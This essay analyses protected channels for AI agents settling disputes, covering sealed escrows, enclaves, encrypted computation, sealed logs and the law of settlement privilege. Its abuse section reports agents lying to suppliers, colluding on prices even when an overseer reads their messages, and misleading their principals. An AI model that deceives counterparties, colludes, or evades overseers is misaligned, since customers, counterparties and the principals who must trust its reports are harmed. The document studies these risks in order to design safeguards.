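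Suppose the buyer's true loss is $40,000. Its agent submits a sealed demand of $35,000, and the supplier's agent submits a sealed offer of $45,000. The demand is lower than the offer, so the firms settle at the midpoint, $40,000. A hearing would have left the buyer with $30,000 and cost the supplier $50,000, so each is $10,000 better off. If the buyer's agent had sent its $35,000 demand directly, the supplier would have had no reason to pay more than that.

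The supplier can't see the buyer's demand without risking a binding deal. If it submits a sealed offer of zero to find out what the buyer wants, the offer will be too low to meet any demand, and the supplier will learn nothing.

After a serious offer, silence does reveal something. Suppose buyers always demand $5,000 less than they lost, and the supplier submits a sealed offer of $30,000. This buyer demands $35,000, so there is no match. The supplier can now rule out losses below $35,000, which raises its estimate of the average loss from $40,000 to $47,500. The higher estimate helps the buyer in later talks. It also gives buyers with smaller losses a reason to stay out of the escrow, so that the supplier will mistake them for buyers with larger losses.

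A successful match reveals even more. The supplier knows it offered $45,000 and paid $40,000, so it can work out that the buyer would have taken $35,000. Miller and Gertner point out that this comes too late to matter because the case is over. But if the firms deal with each other every month, the supplier can use the figure next time.

Miller and Gertner's model shows how much an escrow might save. After the sealed offers, the buyer can make an open demand, and if that fails, the supplier makes a final offer. If each firm spends $1,000 preparing between those two steps and the other figures in the parts dispute stay the same, then without an escrow the supplier offers $30,000 and half of all disputes go to a hearing. With an escrow, buyers that lost less than $24,000 settle at once for $33,000, the supplier's final offer to the rest rises to $34,000, and only 40% of disputes go to a hearing.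 Together the firms save an average of $2,200 per dispute, all of which goes to the buyer. This is the most favourable of several possible outcomes. In the least favourable, neither firm seals an offer because neither expects the other to.

Repeated attempts weaken the design. If the buyer leaves its demand at $35,000 and the supplier can keep trying, the supplier can start at $20,000 and raise its offer gradually until it reaches the buyer's demand. The supplier then pays about $35,000 instead of $40,000, and a buyer that expects this will demand more from the start. Miller and Gertner would therefore allow only one attempt, and perhaps another after the parties exchange evidence. The limit is essential for AI agents because software can make a thousand attempts in a second.

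Merely proposing an escrow may make a supplier look as if it expects to lose, because the parties with the weakest cases have the most to gain from one. Miller and Gertner propose that courts offer an escrow in every case, so that no party has to ask for one. Parties would still be free not to settle, since they could submit an absurd sealed figure or none at all.

Laboratory results depend on the details. The experiment in *Settlement escrows* (2004) followed Miller and Gertner's design and found significantly higher settlement rates with an escrow when one side had private information. *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?* (Gabuthy and Marchand, 2004) tested a variant used by online services that also settles near misses. If the defendant's offer plus 30% reaches the plaintiff's demand, the software settles the case at the midpoint between the offer and the demand.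 For example, an offer of $35,000 and a demand of $45,000 would settle at $40,000.

Defendants exploited the near-miss rule in an experiment by Gabuthy and Marchand, in which 160 people bargained for 40 rounds each. Without the rule, defendants offered within about 6% of the most they were willing to pay. With it, they offered 27% less than their maximum when agreement was fairly easy, and 14% less when it was harder. Plaintiffs hardly changed their demands. Gabuthy and Marchand conclude that the rule failed to promote agreements. Their comparison favors the version without the rule, though, because in that version the defendant paid the plaintiff's demand and so gained nothing by offering less than its maximum. A midpoint rule gives both sides some reason to misstate their limits. If the buyer demands $1,000 more and the offers still cross, it gets $500 more.

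A newer experiment suggests that help with near misses need not have this effect. In the version Hakimov (2026) registered in *Online Dispute Resolution*, the platform responds to incompatible requests by estimating what each side would really accept and recommending a compromise, which either can refuse. According to a July 2026 update, the requests did not differ significantly from those in an ordinary sealed-bid procedure. Hakimov has not posted how many pairs reached agreement.

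Outside the laboratory, the best-known service was Cybersettle. According to the dispute resolution blog Indisputably, each side submitted three figures, the program reported whether a settlement range existed, and New York City was the main client. The Law Gazette reports a lawyer's account of a dispute over roughly £2,000 in unpaid course fees in the online civil court of England and Wales. Telephone mediation had failed, but the parties settled within an hour of starting to use a blind-bidding tool. We can tell from these cases that people will use sealed offers, but not how many would have settled anyway.

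The intermediary is the weak point. If it keeps the figures, a later adversary can subpoena them, and if it destroys them, nobody can prove that it compared them honestly. Sealed offers also contain only figures, so the buyer can't show why it lost $40,000, and the supplier can't promise to fix its booking system. Miller and Gertner suggest letting the parties bid on a menu of settlement packages, which would help with promises but not with evidence.

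### An enclave that deletes failed talks

*NDAI Agreements* proposes a channel that can carry evidence and explanations too. Inventors have to reveal an idea to sell it, a problem economists call the disclosure paradox. Disputes have a milder version of this problem. The supplier won't pay for a $40,000 loss without seeing evidence, but the evidence may show how little stock the buyer keeps and how badly a delay hurts the buyer's business. If the talks fail, the supplier can still use that information in the next price negotiation.

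In the parts dispute, an enclave could work like this:

1. The firms agree on a program and inspect its code. The program lets their agents exchange messages and releases nothing except an agreement.
2. A cloud company starts the program in an enclave. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program's initial code and settings, then signs a report containing it. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the report also includes a fresh number chosen by whoever is checking, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
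3. Each firm checks the signature, the number and the fingerprint. This is attestation.
4. The firms load their agents, instructions and documents through encrypted connections. The supplier sets a cap of $50,000, which the program enforces.
5. The agents bargain. If both accept a deal, the program releases it. If either leaves or time runs out, the program deletes the talks.

The cap protects a principal whose agent makes mistakes. In one calculation in *NDAI Agreements*, a buyer could tolerate random payment errors 50% larger than it could without the cap before staying out of the enclave became the better choice.

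Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is any good. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chipmaker's enclaves, stresses that they protect the environment and not the program running in it. If a programming error copies each message to an ordinary log, the enclave will run the faulty code as written. A firm also has to check that the fingerprint matches the code it read, which normally means rebuilding the program and comparing fingerprints. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether people can do this with real enclave programs, notes that ordinary users can rely on checks by a wider community, as a small buyer would probably have to. The language model must also run in an enclave, because an agent that sends its prompts to an outside provider leaves a copy there.

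The company that houses the machine can also attack it. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the user doesn't have to trust the cloud company's software but does have to trust the company not to tamper with the hardware. This weakness is partly a design choice, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend toward enclaves that run faster but are less resistant to physical attack. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory. They could also obtain attestation keys that would let an attacker run AI programs with no protection while appearing to have it. So neither the supplier nor the buyer should house the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation, as well as the chipmaker, vouch for a machine, which would help a firm tell whether it is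 in a guarded data centre.

*NDAI Agreements* treats the remaining risk as a limit on the value of the secrets an enclave can safely hold. Suppose an operator who steals a secret has a 10% chance of being caught and would then lose $90,000. Theft doesn't pay if the secret is worth less than $10,000. If the secret is divided among three independent operators who must all collude to read it, each gets only a third of the gain, and the chance that at least one is caught rises to 27%. The limit then rises to about $100,000. Knowing the buyer's loss would be worth at most $20,000 to the supplier, because that is the width of the settlement range. But an admission about a faulty booking system could be worth far more to hundreds of other customers. And if all three operators use the same chip, one flaw could expose the whole secret.

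Deletion is hard to prove, too. Nagafuchi's *Sealed Trade Protocol* describes a similar system for private sales, where the enclave overwrites its memory when the talks end. Nagafuchi acknowledges that there is no standard way yet to attest to the deletion. The system has working code for payments but not for the agents. Nagafuchi also notes that a failed negotiation gives each side some idea of the other's limit, as silence does in an escrow.

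When everything works, the firms can prove that an approved program started and what deal it released, but not how the agents reached that deal. The agents may need persuading to use the protection, because some models became more guarded after a valid attestation. If the enclave is breached, the firms are worse off than with an ordinary channel, because their agents will have spoken more freely in the enclave.

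### Computing a deal without showing the figures

Secure multi-party computation hides each side's figure mathematically, so no intermediary or special chip needs access to both. A simplified version for two firms uses a form of encryption that allows arithmetic on numbers without decrypting them.

The buyer's agent encrypts its $35,000 limit with a key that only it can open and sends it to the supplier's agent. The supplier's agent can't read the limit, but it can subtract the encrypted number from its own $45,000 limit. It then multiplies the difference by a secret random number, say 7,319, and sends back the result, which the buyer's agent decrypts as 73,190,000. The number is positive, so the limits overlap, but the buyer can't tell that the gap was $10,000. A negative number would have meant no deal. Real protocols disguise the gap more thoroughly and check for cheating.

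*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) uses a test of this sort before agents bargain over insurance or supplies. The test takes 120 milliseconds on a fast device and raised the rate of successful negotiations by 8%, because agents no longer wasted time on hopeless ones. Each later offer comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the offer is within the sender's limits without revealing anything else about those limits. The proof can stop an agent from exceeding its authority, but it doesn't stop a principal from choosing misleading limits.

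A non-binding test is also easy to abuse. If the supplier knows that the buyer's limit is between $30,000 and $50,000, it can enter false limits and find the real one to within $1,000 in five tests. An escrow is safer because a match commits the supplier to pay. The firms would need either the same commitment here or a strict cap on the number of tests.

Perfect encryption also can't hide what the answer implies. If the computation returns the midpoint, each side can work out the other's figure, just as it can with an escrow. The program could instead draw a price at random and report only whether both sides accept it. That would hide the limits better and remove the reason to shade them, since a firm's own figure would no longer affect the price. But with limits of $35,000 and $45,000 and a price drawn at random between $20,000 and $60,000, these firms would settle only one time in four.

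The method suits numbers much better than conversation. Nagafuchi explains that the parties must define the whole computation in advance, which rules out open-ended bargaining in ordinary language. Running a language model on encrypted text is possible in principle but would be several orders of magnitude slower. Proofs about selected facts can leave out other facts that matter. *NDAI Agreements* gives the example of a buyer who sees proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds and assumes it is a forklift, when it is actually an elephant. Likewise, the parts buyer might prove that its factory system recorded $40,000 in losses, but the supplier would still not know whether the late parts caused them.

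Each firm still has its own figure on file, and a court could order the firm to produce it. If each firm signs a cryptographic commitment to its figure, it can later prove what it entered. That would help a principal check its agent, but neither firm could prove that the other's figure was honest.

### A sealed log

A sealed log keeps the whole conversation but prevents anyone from reading it without good reason. The agents have to talk on a neutral party's server or in an enclave, because sealing the log is pointless if each firm has its own copy. When the talks end, the program encrypts the record and splits the key into three parts, one for each firm and one for a neutral party such as a retired judge. Any two parts open the log. The firms can open it together, or one firm can open it with the neutral party's help after showing, for example, that the other side probably lied about its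 loss. The neutral party could first read the record privately and release only the messages that matter, much as a judge can hold a private hearing before ordering disclosure from a mediation.

Roy and Singh describe a log that would suit this purpose, although they designed it to explain agents' decisions to users. The system chains its entries together as Stone's protocol does, and periodically publishes a combined fingerprint of them on a public blockchain. If someone alters an old message, the recomputed fingerprint will no longer match the published one. The neutral party can also release one message out of a thousand and prove that it is genuine with about ten fingerprints, without showing the others. *Agent-Native Applications* proposes a software layer for checking a company's messages, and the audit records that layer produces could go into the same sealed store.

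Splitting the key between the two firms does little to protect the record from a court. A court with jurisdiction over both firms could order them to use their parts of the key, whatever showing their contract requires. If the neutral party held the whole key, the court could subpoena that party instead. The record could also be stolen, so a record kept for ten years needs good security for that whole time.

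### Deleting or sealing

Deletion gives stronger protection than sealing, because nobody can subpoena or steal a conversation that no longer exists. A sealed log might still be opened, and even a small chance of that may be enough to keep an agent quiet. If the supplier's admission about its booking system would cost it $200,000 in claims from other customers, a 5% chance of exposure would cost it $10,000 on average, as much as it saves by avoiding the hearing. A well-advised supplier would still tell its agent to say nothing about the cause.

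But deletion may breach the duty to preserve evidence, which usually applies by the time two firms are negotiating over a claim. The firms could compare talks in the enclave to a telephone call, which nobody has to record. A judge might answer that the messages existed as text and that the firms chose a program to destroy them. The buyer could hardly complain about a deletion it had agreed to, but the next customer or a prosecutor could. Until a court decides the question, a firm that deletes its talks during a dispute is taking a legal risk.

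Deletion also makes misconduct almost impossible to prove. Suppose the buyer's agent claims a $60,000 loss, the supplier pays $55,000, and the supplier later learns that the loss was $20,000. A sealed log would let the supplier show the neutral party its new evidence and ask for the false statement, but after deletion it has only the agreement. The supplier can protect itself by insisting that the agreement state any fact it relied on, such as "the buyer's loss was at least $50,000". This takes little effort and would be sensible in any enclave deal. It doesn't help if the talks fail, because there is no agreement, so there would be no record of a threat made by an agent that then left the talks.

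Sealing seems the better choice when the talks might reveal something that outsiders have a legitimate interest in, such as a safety problem. The case for keeping a guarded record for years is much weaker for a $250 hotel refund. The firms could also seal the log until the time limit for suing over the settlement has passed and then delete it, unless another duty requires them to keep it.

### What the law would have to add

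None of these designs can bind third parties and courts without help from the law. Courts could provide some of that help. Miller and Gertner argue that federal trial courts already have the authority to run settlement escrows. But a court-run escrow would cover only cases already in court, and ideally most disputes between agents would never get there.

Keeping outsiders from seeing the messages is harder, because a federal rule of evidence that creates a privilege needs an Act of Congress. Rule 502(d), which Congress enacted, could serve as a model. It lets a federal judge order that disclosing privileged material in one case doesn't waive the privilege in any other federal or state case. A similar rule for settlement channels could let two firms get an order that keeps the next customer from obtaining their agents' messages. The rule would also have to cover talks before a lawsuit, when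 no judge can issue an order.

A statute would need to define when protection begins. A rule that starts protection with a notice naming the claim would be easier to apply than one that leaves a judge to guess the starting point later. Like Rule 408, the statute should leave unprotected any records that exist independently of the negotiations, such as the booking log.

The law would also have to address software intermediaries. The Uniform Mediation Act defines a mediator as an individual, so its privilege probably doesn't cover talks hosted by a program that compares sealed offers or carries messages between agents. A legislature could extend the definition to programs that meet certain conditions, such as having a published fingerprint and an independent inspection.

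A statute on sealed logs should specify who decides whether to open one, what the applicant must show, and what anyone may do with the messages afterwards. Without limits on later use, a party could use a log opened to investigate a threat as evidence for an unrelated claim. The statute should also state that keeping a sealed log satisfies the duty to preserve evidence. If legislators also want to allow deletion, they need to create an explicit exception to that duty. They could then require the firms to keep the agreement, their instructions to the agents and the attestation report.

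A national law would still leave gaps. If the parts buyer is in Ohio and the supplier is in Germany, a German court wouldn't have to respect an American privilege. A state statute might not protect the talks even within the United States, since federal courts generally apply their own law of privilege to federal claims. The agents and the people instructing them would need to know which courts might read the agents' messages before relying on the channel.

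## How a protected channel could be abused

Even a channel that works as designed could do harm, because people could use it to hide things that a court, a customer or a regulator ought to see. Premise 4 is that the gains from protection exceed this harm. Courts and legislatures already have answers to most of the obvious abuses. But they developed those answers for people who exchange a few letters or meet for an afternoon, and two agents could exchange thousands of messages in that time.

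### Hiding evidence in the talks

The supplier can't hide its booking log by attaching it to a settlement offer, because Rule 408 doesn't protect records that exist independently of the talks. This limit works as well for agents as for people.

A protected channel could be abused if a new statute also barred evidence that a party had found with the help of the talks. A supplier's agent could then send the buyer's agent ten thousand internal records on the first day, and the supplier could later object to the use of any of them because the buyer had learned of it through the channel. Rule 408 limits the use of what the parties said but doesn't stop anyone from following up a lead. A statute for agents should also let parties follow up leads, even though this makes candour riskier.

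Evidence created for the talks is a harder problem. In Ramada v. Rauch, a 1981 case cited in the committee note in Smith's report, a federal appeals court excluded an architect's report on defects in a motel because the report would not have existed without the negotiations. California's mediation law can protect even photographs and witness statements prepared for a mediation, as the state's supreme court confirmed in Rojas, a 2004 case about mould in an apartment complex. Some of this evidence can't be replaced, such as a photograph of a mouldy wall that has since been repaired.

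The supplier could also have its agent investigate the booking failure inside the channel, so that the only written explanation of what went wrong is protected. The buyer's agent can repeat the analysis in minutes if it gets the underlying records, so this is a smaller problem than losing evidence that nobody can recreate, such as a photograph of a broken part taken before the supplier scrapped it. A statute could protect what the agents write about such a photograph but not the photograph itself.

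### Lies and threats

Rule 408 doesn't protect fraud. Under the 2006 committee note, a court may hear settlement talk that shows a party lied to get the deal. The note also cites Uforma v. NLRB, a 1997 labour case in which an appeals court admitted threats made in settlement talks because the threats were the wrong at issue. So if the buyer's agent sends a forged invoice and the supplier pays, the supplier can use the messages to prove the fraud. Fraud usually requires somebody to know that the statement was false, which may be hard to show if the agent made up the figure on its own. But a party can often undo a contract over an important false statement even when nobody meant to deceive.

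If the talks fail, there is no contract to undo, and a party that lied faces very little penalty. The supplier can't use what the buyer said in the talks to contradict the buyer's testimony at the hearing.

English courts make an exception for the worst conduct, but they apply it sparingly. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Unilever Plc v. Proctor & Gamble Co* (2000). The two companies held a "without prejudice" meeting in Frankfurt to discuss several disputes. According to Unilever, Procter & Gamble's lawyer said there that the company would soon sue in Britain over Unilever's washing tablets, which it claimed infringed its patent on a laundry process. English law lets a business sue over an unjustified patent threat, and Unilever did. The court threw out the case because a warning about a possible lawsuit is a normal part of settlement talks. It would have lifted the protection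 only if keeping the talks secret would have covered up perjury, blackmail or other "unambiguous impropriety".

Later decisions show how narrow this exception is. In 2003, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Berry Trade Ltd and Another v Moussavi and others* that even a serious and substantial risk of perjury was not enough to lift the protection. The law firm HSF Kramer (2010) reports a similar result in a 2009 case. An Irish court did lift the protection in a case summarised by Decisis, a legal digest, where one side had hinted that Swiss criminal proceedings might expand to include the other unless it negotiated and paid.

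One of the arguments in *Unilever* for broad protection is weaker for agents. The judges thought that people can't speak freely in a long, unscripted meeting if they have to monitor every sentence. Software can check every sentence before sending it, and a court could separate a threat from the offers around it more easily in an agent's messages than in someone's notes of a meeting. But an agent that checks every sentence for legal risk may write the guarded messages that the channel was supposed to make unnecessary.

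Small lies told across many disputes are the bigger problem. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, an account of a simulated vending business, a Claude model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Suppose a firm's agent overstates the firm's losses by $1,000 in each of 1,000 disputes. The firm may gain as much as $1 million, but no single counterparty has enough at stake to sue, and each sees only its own conversation. The exception for impropriety won't help, because none of these lies resembles blackmail. Someone would have to compare many conversations to notice the pattern, and deleting them would make that impossible.

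### Fishing for the other side's limit

A party may also open talks that it doesn't intend to finish, just to find out what the other side would accept. In the parts dispute, this could save the supplier $15,000 on average. A supplier that doesn't know the buyer's loss does best by offering $30,000, and each dispute then costs it an average of $45,000, including hearings. If its agent finds out the loss first, the supplier can offer $10,000 less than the loss, the least the buyer would take, and its average cost falls to $30,000. Of the $15,000 saved, $10,000 corresponds to hearing costs that the two firms avoid, and $5,000 is at the buyer's expense.

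Fishing can produce more settlements in the short run, but it does harm later, when buyers learn to expect it and tell their agents to reveal nothing.

The usual legal answer is to protect only genuine attempts to settle. In Re Daintrey, an 1893 case that *Unilever* discusses, a debtor wrote "without prejudice" on a letter saying that he couldn't pay his debts. The court let a creditor use the letter in bankruptcy proceedings because the label had no effect without a dispute to settle. But if sham talks lose protection, the supplier still keeps the information it gained. The buyer could also be hurt if its own honest concessions became admissible.

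California's mediation law makes bad faith harder to punish. In Foxgate (2001), the state's supreme court held that a mediator could not tell the judge that a party had refused to participate in good faith, and that the judge could not consider such a report. The court accepted that some bad behaviour would go unpunished, because it thought people would speak less freely if an opponent could accuse them of bad faith afterwards.

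Rules on legal costs are a partial answer. In England, a party can make an offer "without prejudice save as to costs", which the judge may read only when deciding who pays the costs. The drafters' notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 408. Compromise and Offers to Compromise* (1975) mention a narrower version that American federal courts have for certain formal offers. A tribunal for agents could easily do the same by unlocking the final offers after its ruling. If the buyer had offered to take $38,000 and then won $40,000, the supplier might have to pay the buyer's hearing costs as well.

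This would discourage a supplier from fishing for information and then refusing every reasonable offer, but not from using what it learned to push the buyer into a low settlement, because no tribunal would then rule on the costs. Binding sealed offers are a better defence against the second tactic.

### Rivals that settle too well

The buyer and the supplier want different prices, so neither is likely to help the other cheat its customers. But a settlement between two competing suppliers can include a promise to stop competing.

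The US Supreme Court dealt with such a settlement in FTC v. Actavis in 2013. Solvay held a patent on AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and had sued companies that wanted to sell cheaper generic versions. The generic makers agreed to stay off the market until 2015, more than five years before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay them millions of dollars, including an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year to Actavis for nine years. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, argued that Solvay was sharing its monopoly profits to delay competition. A lower court had treated the deal as lawful because it kept the generics out for no longer than the patent could have. The Supreme Court held instead that such a settlement can break competition law and that judges must weigh its actual effects.

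Under a 2003 statute, drug companies must also file settlements of this kind with the competition authorities. Filing works for a few large agreements about known products, but agents could settle thousands of small disputes between rivals. They might resolve a $500 dispute over a misdelivered pallet and agree on next month's prices in the same thread. The price agreement would have nothing to do with the pallet, so Rule 408 should not protect it, but an authority would have to see the messages to know that.

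Language models can keep prices high without sending messages. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had AI agents run four competing firms in a simulated market for 200 periods. The agents could see past prices but not communicate. When all four used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over ordinary competition, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, because they raised prices so far that they lost too many sales. These were small, cheap models with little or no reasoning enabled, so the percentages may not apply to stronger ones.

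How a firm uses its model can also affect whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents choosing a price each period from a detailed market history could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and updated their pricing only occasionally, moved toward competitive prices. An authority would therefore need to know what information a firm's agent gets and how often it updates its pricing, as well as which model and instructions the firm uses.

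This kind of collusion needs no messages, so banning protected channels wouldn't stop it, and reading the messages wouldn't reveal it. But competition law generally requires an agreement, and two firms that only watch and follow each other's prices have usually not made one. The messages may therefore be the only proof that separates illegal price-fixing from lawful imitation, so a channel that hides them from the authorities is especially valuable to a cartel.

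Messages probably also raise prices. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a market with five sellers, five buyers and a competitive price of $90. They varied whether the sellers could message each other, whether an overseer read those messages, and whether a chief executive threatened to shut down sellers that didn't keep their profit margins up.

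| Sellers' situation | Average sale price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure to profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure to profit | $96.16 | $450 |

The first two rows cover only ten sessions each, so the difference in sale price between them could be chance, although sellers who could talk also asked for higher prices and showed more intent to coordinate. They didn't earn more. The last two rows are more worrying for oversight, because the overseer made almost no difference once the sellers were under pressure to profit. These agents used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

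Newer models also make price agreements when they have the chance. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a 2026 Andon Labs simulation in which rival vending machine operators could email each other and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in total, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Customers benefited because these cartels were unreliable, and a protected channel that helped agents make enforceable promises would make such cartels more reliable.

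Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction brought prices down almost to cost, but Lee describes an experiment in a different kind of market where a prohibition in the prompt failed and only outside enforcement reduced collusion. A law on protected channels should therefore not protect any discussion of future prices, customers or territories between competitors, and should let competition authorities inspect their talks. Both safeguards would have little effect if competitors could use a channel that deletes everything.

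### Selling silence about a hazard

Daughety and Reinganum's work on later claimants raises a more serious concern when the dispute involves a danger to health. *Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) begins with a chemical leak at a Xerox plant near Webster, New York. Xerox told local residents about the leak and assured them it posed no long-term health risk. Two families later sued over illnesses that included a rare cancer in a teenage girl. Xerox settled in 1988 for about $4.75 million without admitting liability, and the judge sealed the records and forbade both sides to discuss the case publicly.

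The parts dispute shows where hush money comes from. Suppose the supplier's next customer also loses $40,000 because of the booking system, and would go to a hearing if it realized the supplier was at fault. The customer has a 60% chance of realizing this if the supplier's settlement with the first buyer is open, but only 20% if it is secret. A hearing would cost the supplier $50,000, so secrecy saves it $20,000 on average, and the first buyer can demand a share of that. The next customer would have gained $30,000 from a hearing, so secrecy costs it $12,000 on average. The other $8,000 is a net saving from fewer hearings.

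If the first buyer gets the whole $20,000, the two customers are better off on average, although the second would probably consider this unfair. *Hush money* finds that secrecy can have this effect when the defendant's fault in one case reveals little about its fault in another, so Daughety and Reinganum don't recommend allowing or banning secrecy in every case.

Daughety and Reinganum's 2002 model covers cases in which the same fault harmed every victim, as a faulty booking system might. Secrecy still reduces the total cost of trials, but the first victim now gains less from it than the second loses. Their example is a lawsuit in which 178 residents of two North Carolina trailer parks accused the oil company Conoco of letting gasoline leak into their drinking water. Conoco settled secretly during the trial while facing more than fifty similar claims elsewhere.

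They suggest that courts should presume against secrecy in cases like this. A court could require a firm that wants a secret settlement to testify that it knows of no one else with the same problem, and penalize it if the testimony is false. This should work rather well for agents, because a supplier whose agents handle all its complaints can search those complaints for the same booking error in seconds and would have little excuse for not knowing.

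Some states restrict secrecy about public hazards. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars courts from issuing orders that conceal such a hazard and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. A machine part that failed a safety test could be a public hazard, but a late delivery is not.

These laws mostly deal with the settlement and the court's records, but a hazard may come up only in the talks. If the supplier's agent mentions the failed safety test in the 3,000th message, the people at both firms may never read it. A law on protected channels should void any promise not to report a danger to a regulator. It should also require firms to search their agents' talks for safety problems and show the results to a person. And it shouldn't let an enclave delete talks about a product that could injure somebody, because firms couldn't search them afterward.

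### Secrecy against the principal

Confidentiality can also protect a bad representative from their own client, as it did in the Supreme Court of California's *Cassel v. Super. Ct* (2011). Michael Cassel was fighting a lawsuit over his rights to the Von Dutch clothing label, and had agreed with his lawyers to settle for no less than $2 million. After 14 hours of mediation, he signed for $1.25 million. He then sued the lawyers, alleging that they had called him greedy, threatened to abandon him just before the trial, misrepresented the terms, and followed him to the bathroom to keep pressing him to settle.

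Most of the evidence was in private conversations between Cassel and his lawyers. The court excluded them because California's statute covers anything people say "for the purpose of" a mediation, not just what they say to the mediator or the other side. Cassel couldn't lift the protection alone, because the lawyers counted as participants too. The judges recognised that this could make it harder for him to prove his case, but thought only the legislature could create an exception.

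Justice Chin reluctantly agreed, but warned that the decision would shield lawyers' incompetent or even deceptive advice from malpractice claims. He suggested a law that would allow evidence of that advice only in a lawsuit between the client and the lawyer. The California Law Revision Commission later recommended an exception for malpractice and disciplinary cases, but many opponents feared that it would discourage frank talk, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2018) explains. The legislature instead required lawyers to give clients a single-page notice about mediation confidentiality and have them sign it, which informs clients of the problem but does not solve it.

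The same thing could happen with an agent. Suppose the buyer tells its agent not to accept less than $40,000, the agent accepts $30,000, and the buyer sues the vendor that sold it the agent. Under a statute copied from California's, the vendor might be able to exclude from evidence both the agents' messages and the buyer's own instructions, because the buyer wrote those instructions for the purpose of the talks. If the vendor also hosts the channel, it would control the evidence that its agent failed.

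A signed warning would be even less useful here than for people. A client in mediation can at least watch what their lawyer does, but a firm might sign the notice once and then let its agent settle a thousand disputes. Pan and colleagues found that agents sometimes misled their principals, so asking the agent what happened isn't a safe substitute for reading the transcript.

The Uniform Mediation Act handles this better because it has an exception for malpractice claims against a party's representative. A law on agents should include a similar exception that clearly covers software and its vendor. The *Cassel* judges worried that a client could quote private conversations while the lawyers couldn't use the mediation to put them in context. A complete transcript solves this problem if the court can read all of it and nobody can use it in any other case. The counterparty's admissions would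 then stay protected even though they appear in the buyer's lawsuit against its vendor.

### Letting principals and overseers read

Closing channels to overseers would weaken the monitoring of AI systems because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, reading messages is most useful for detecting open coordination between agents. Supporters of protected channels can reply that the channels need not be closed to everyone. The law could keep the tribunal and other customers from using the talks, and an intermediary could hide limits from the counterparty, while the principal and suitable overseers keep full access.

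This would help with most of the abuses. The buyer could find out that its agent had ignored its instructions, a competition authority could look for price agreements between rivals, and a safety regulator could see the failed test. Giving a regulator access might make the supplier's agent less willing to mention that test. But the channel exists to help two firms resolve a claim, and it's hard to see why it should also help one of them hide a dangerous product.

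But anyone who keeps a copy of the talks may have to hand it over. American courts have mostly refused to let a company show privileged documents to a regulator while withholding them from everyone else. Qwest, a telephone company, gave federal investigators about 220,000 pages of privileged documents under agreements that promised some confidentiality. Investors suing Qwest demanded the same documents, and in 2006 an appeals court ruled that Qwest had given up its privilege by sharing them. If the supplier let a regulator read its settlement talks, its next customer could argue that the supplier had given up its protection in the same way.

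Legislation can prevent this result. Congress already lets a bank give privileged documents to its supervisors without losing the privilege against outsiders. The statute on drug settlements exempts the filed agreements from ordinary freedom-of-information requests. A law on protected channels could combine these rules, so that giving an overseer access wouldn't give anyone else a right to the messages.

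Overseers would also need limits on how they use the messages. Even if a prosecutor can't quote the supplier's admission from private talks, a regulator with a copy can use it to decide where to investigate. This is reasonable for a safety problem, but if regulators did it with every admission about a late delivery, suppliers would soon tell their agents to stop making such admissions.

Legal protection can't prevent accidents either. In the Conoco case, a court clerk mistakenly gave a reporter a copy of the sealed settlement, and the reporter's newspaper published the main details on its front page. Each additional copy increases the risk of a leak. If an exposed admission would cost the supplier $200,000 and a single copy has a 2% chance of leaking, the expected loss is $4,000, which is less than the $10,000 the supplier saves by avoiding a hearing. With three copies that each carry an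 independent 2% risk, the expected loss rises to almost $11,800, and the supplier would do better to keep its agent quiet.

A safer arrangement would keep a single copy on a neutral party's server, where the principal and the overseers could read it but not download it. A court could still demand that copy or question anyone who had read it, so the arrangement would need the same legal protection as the copies it replaces.
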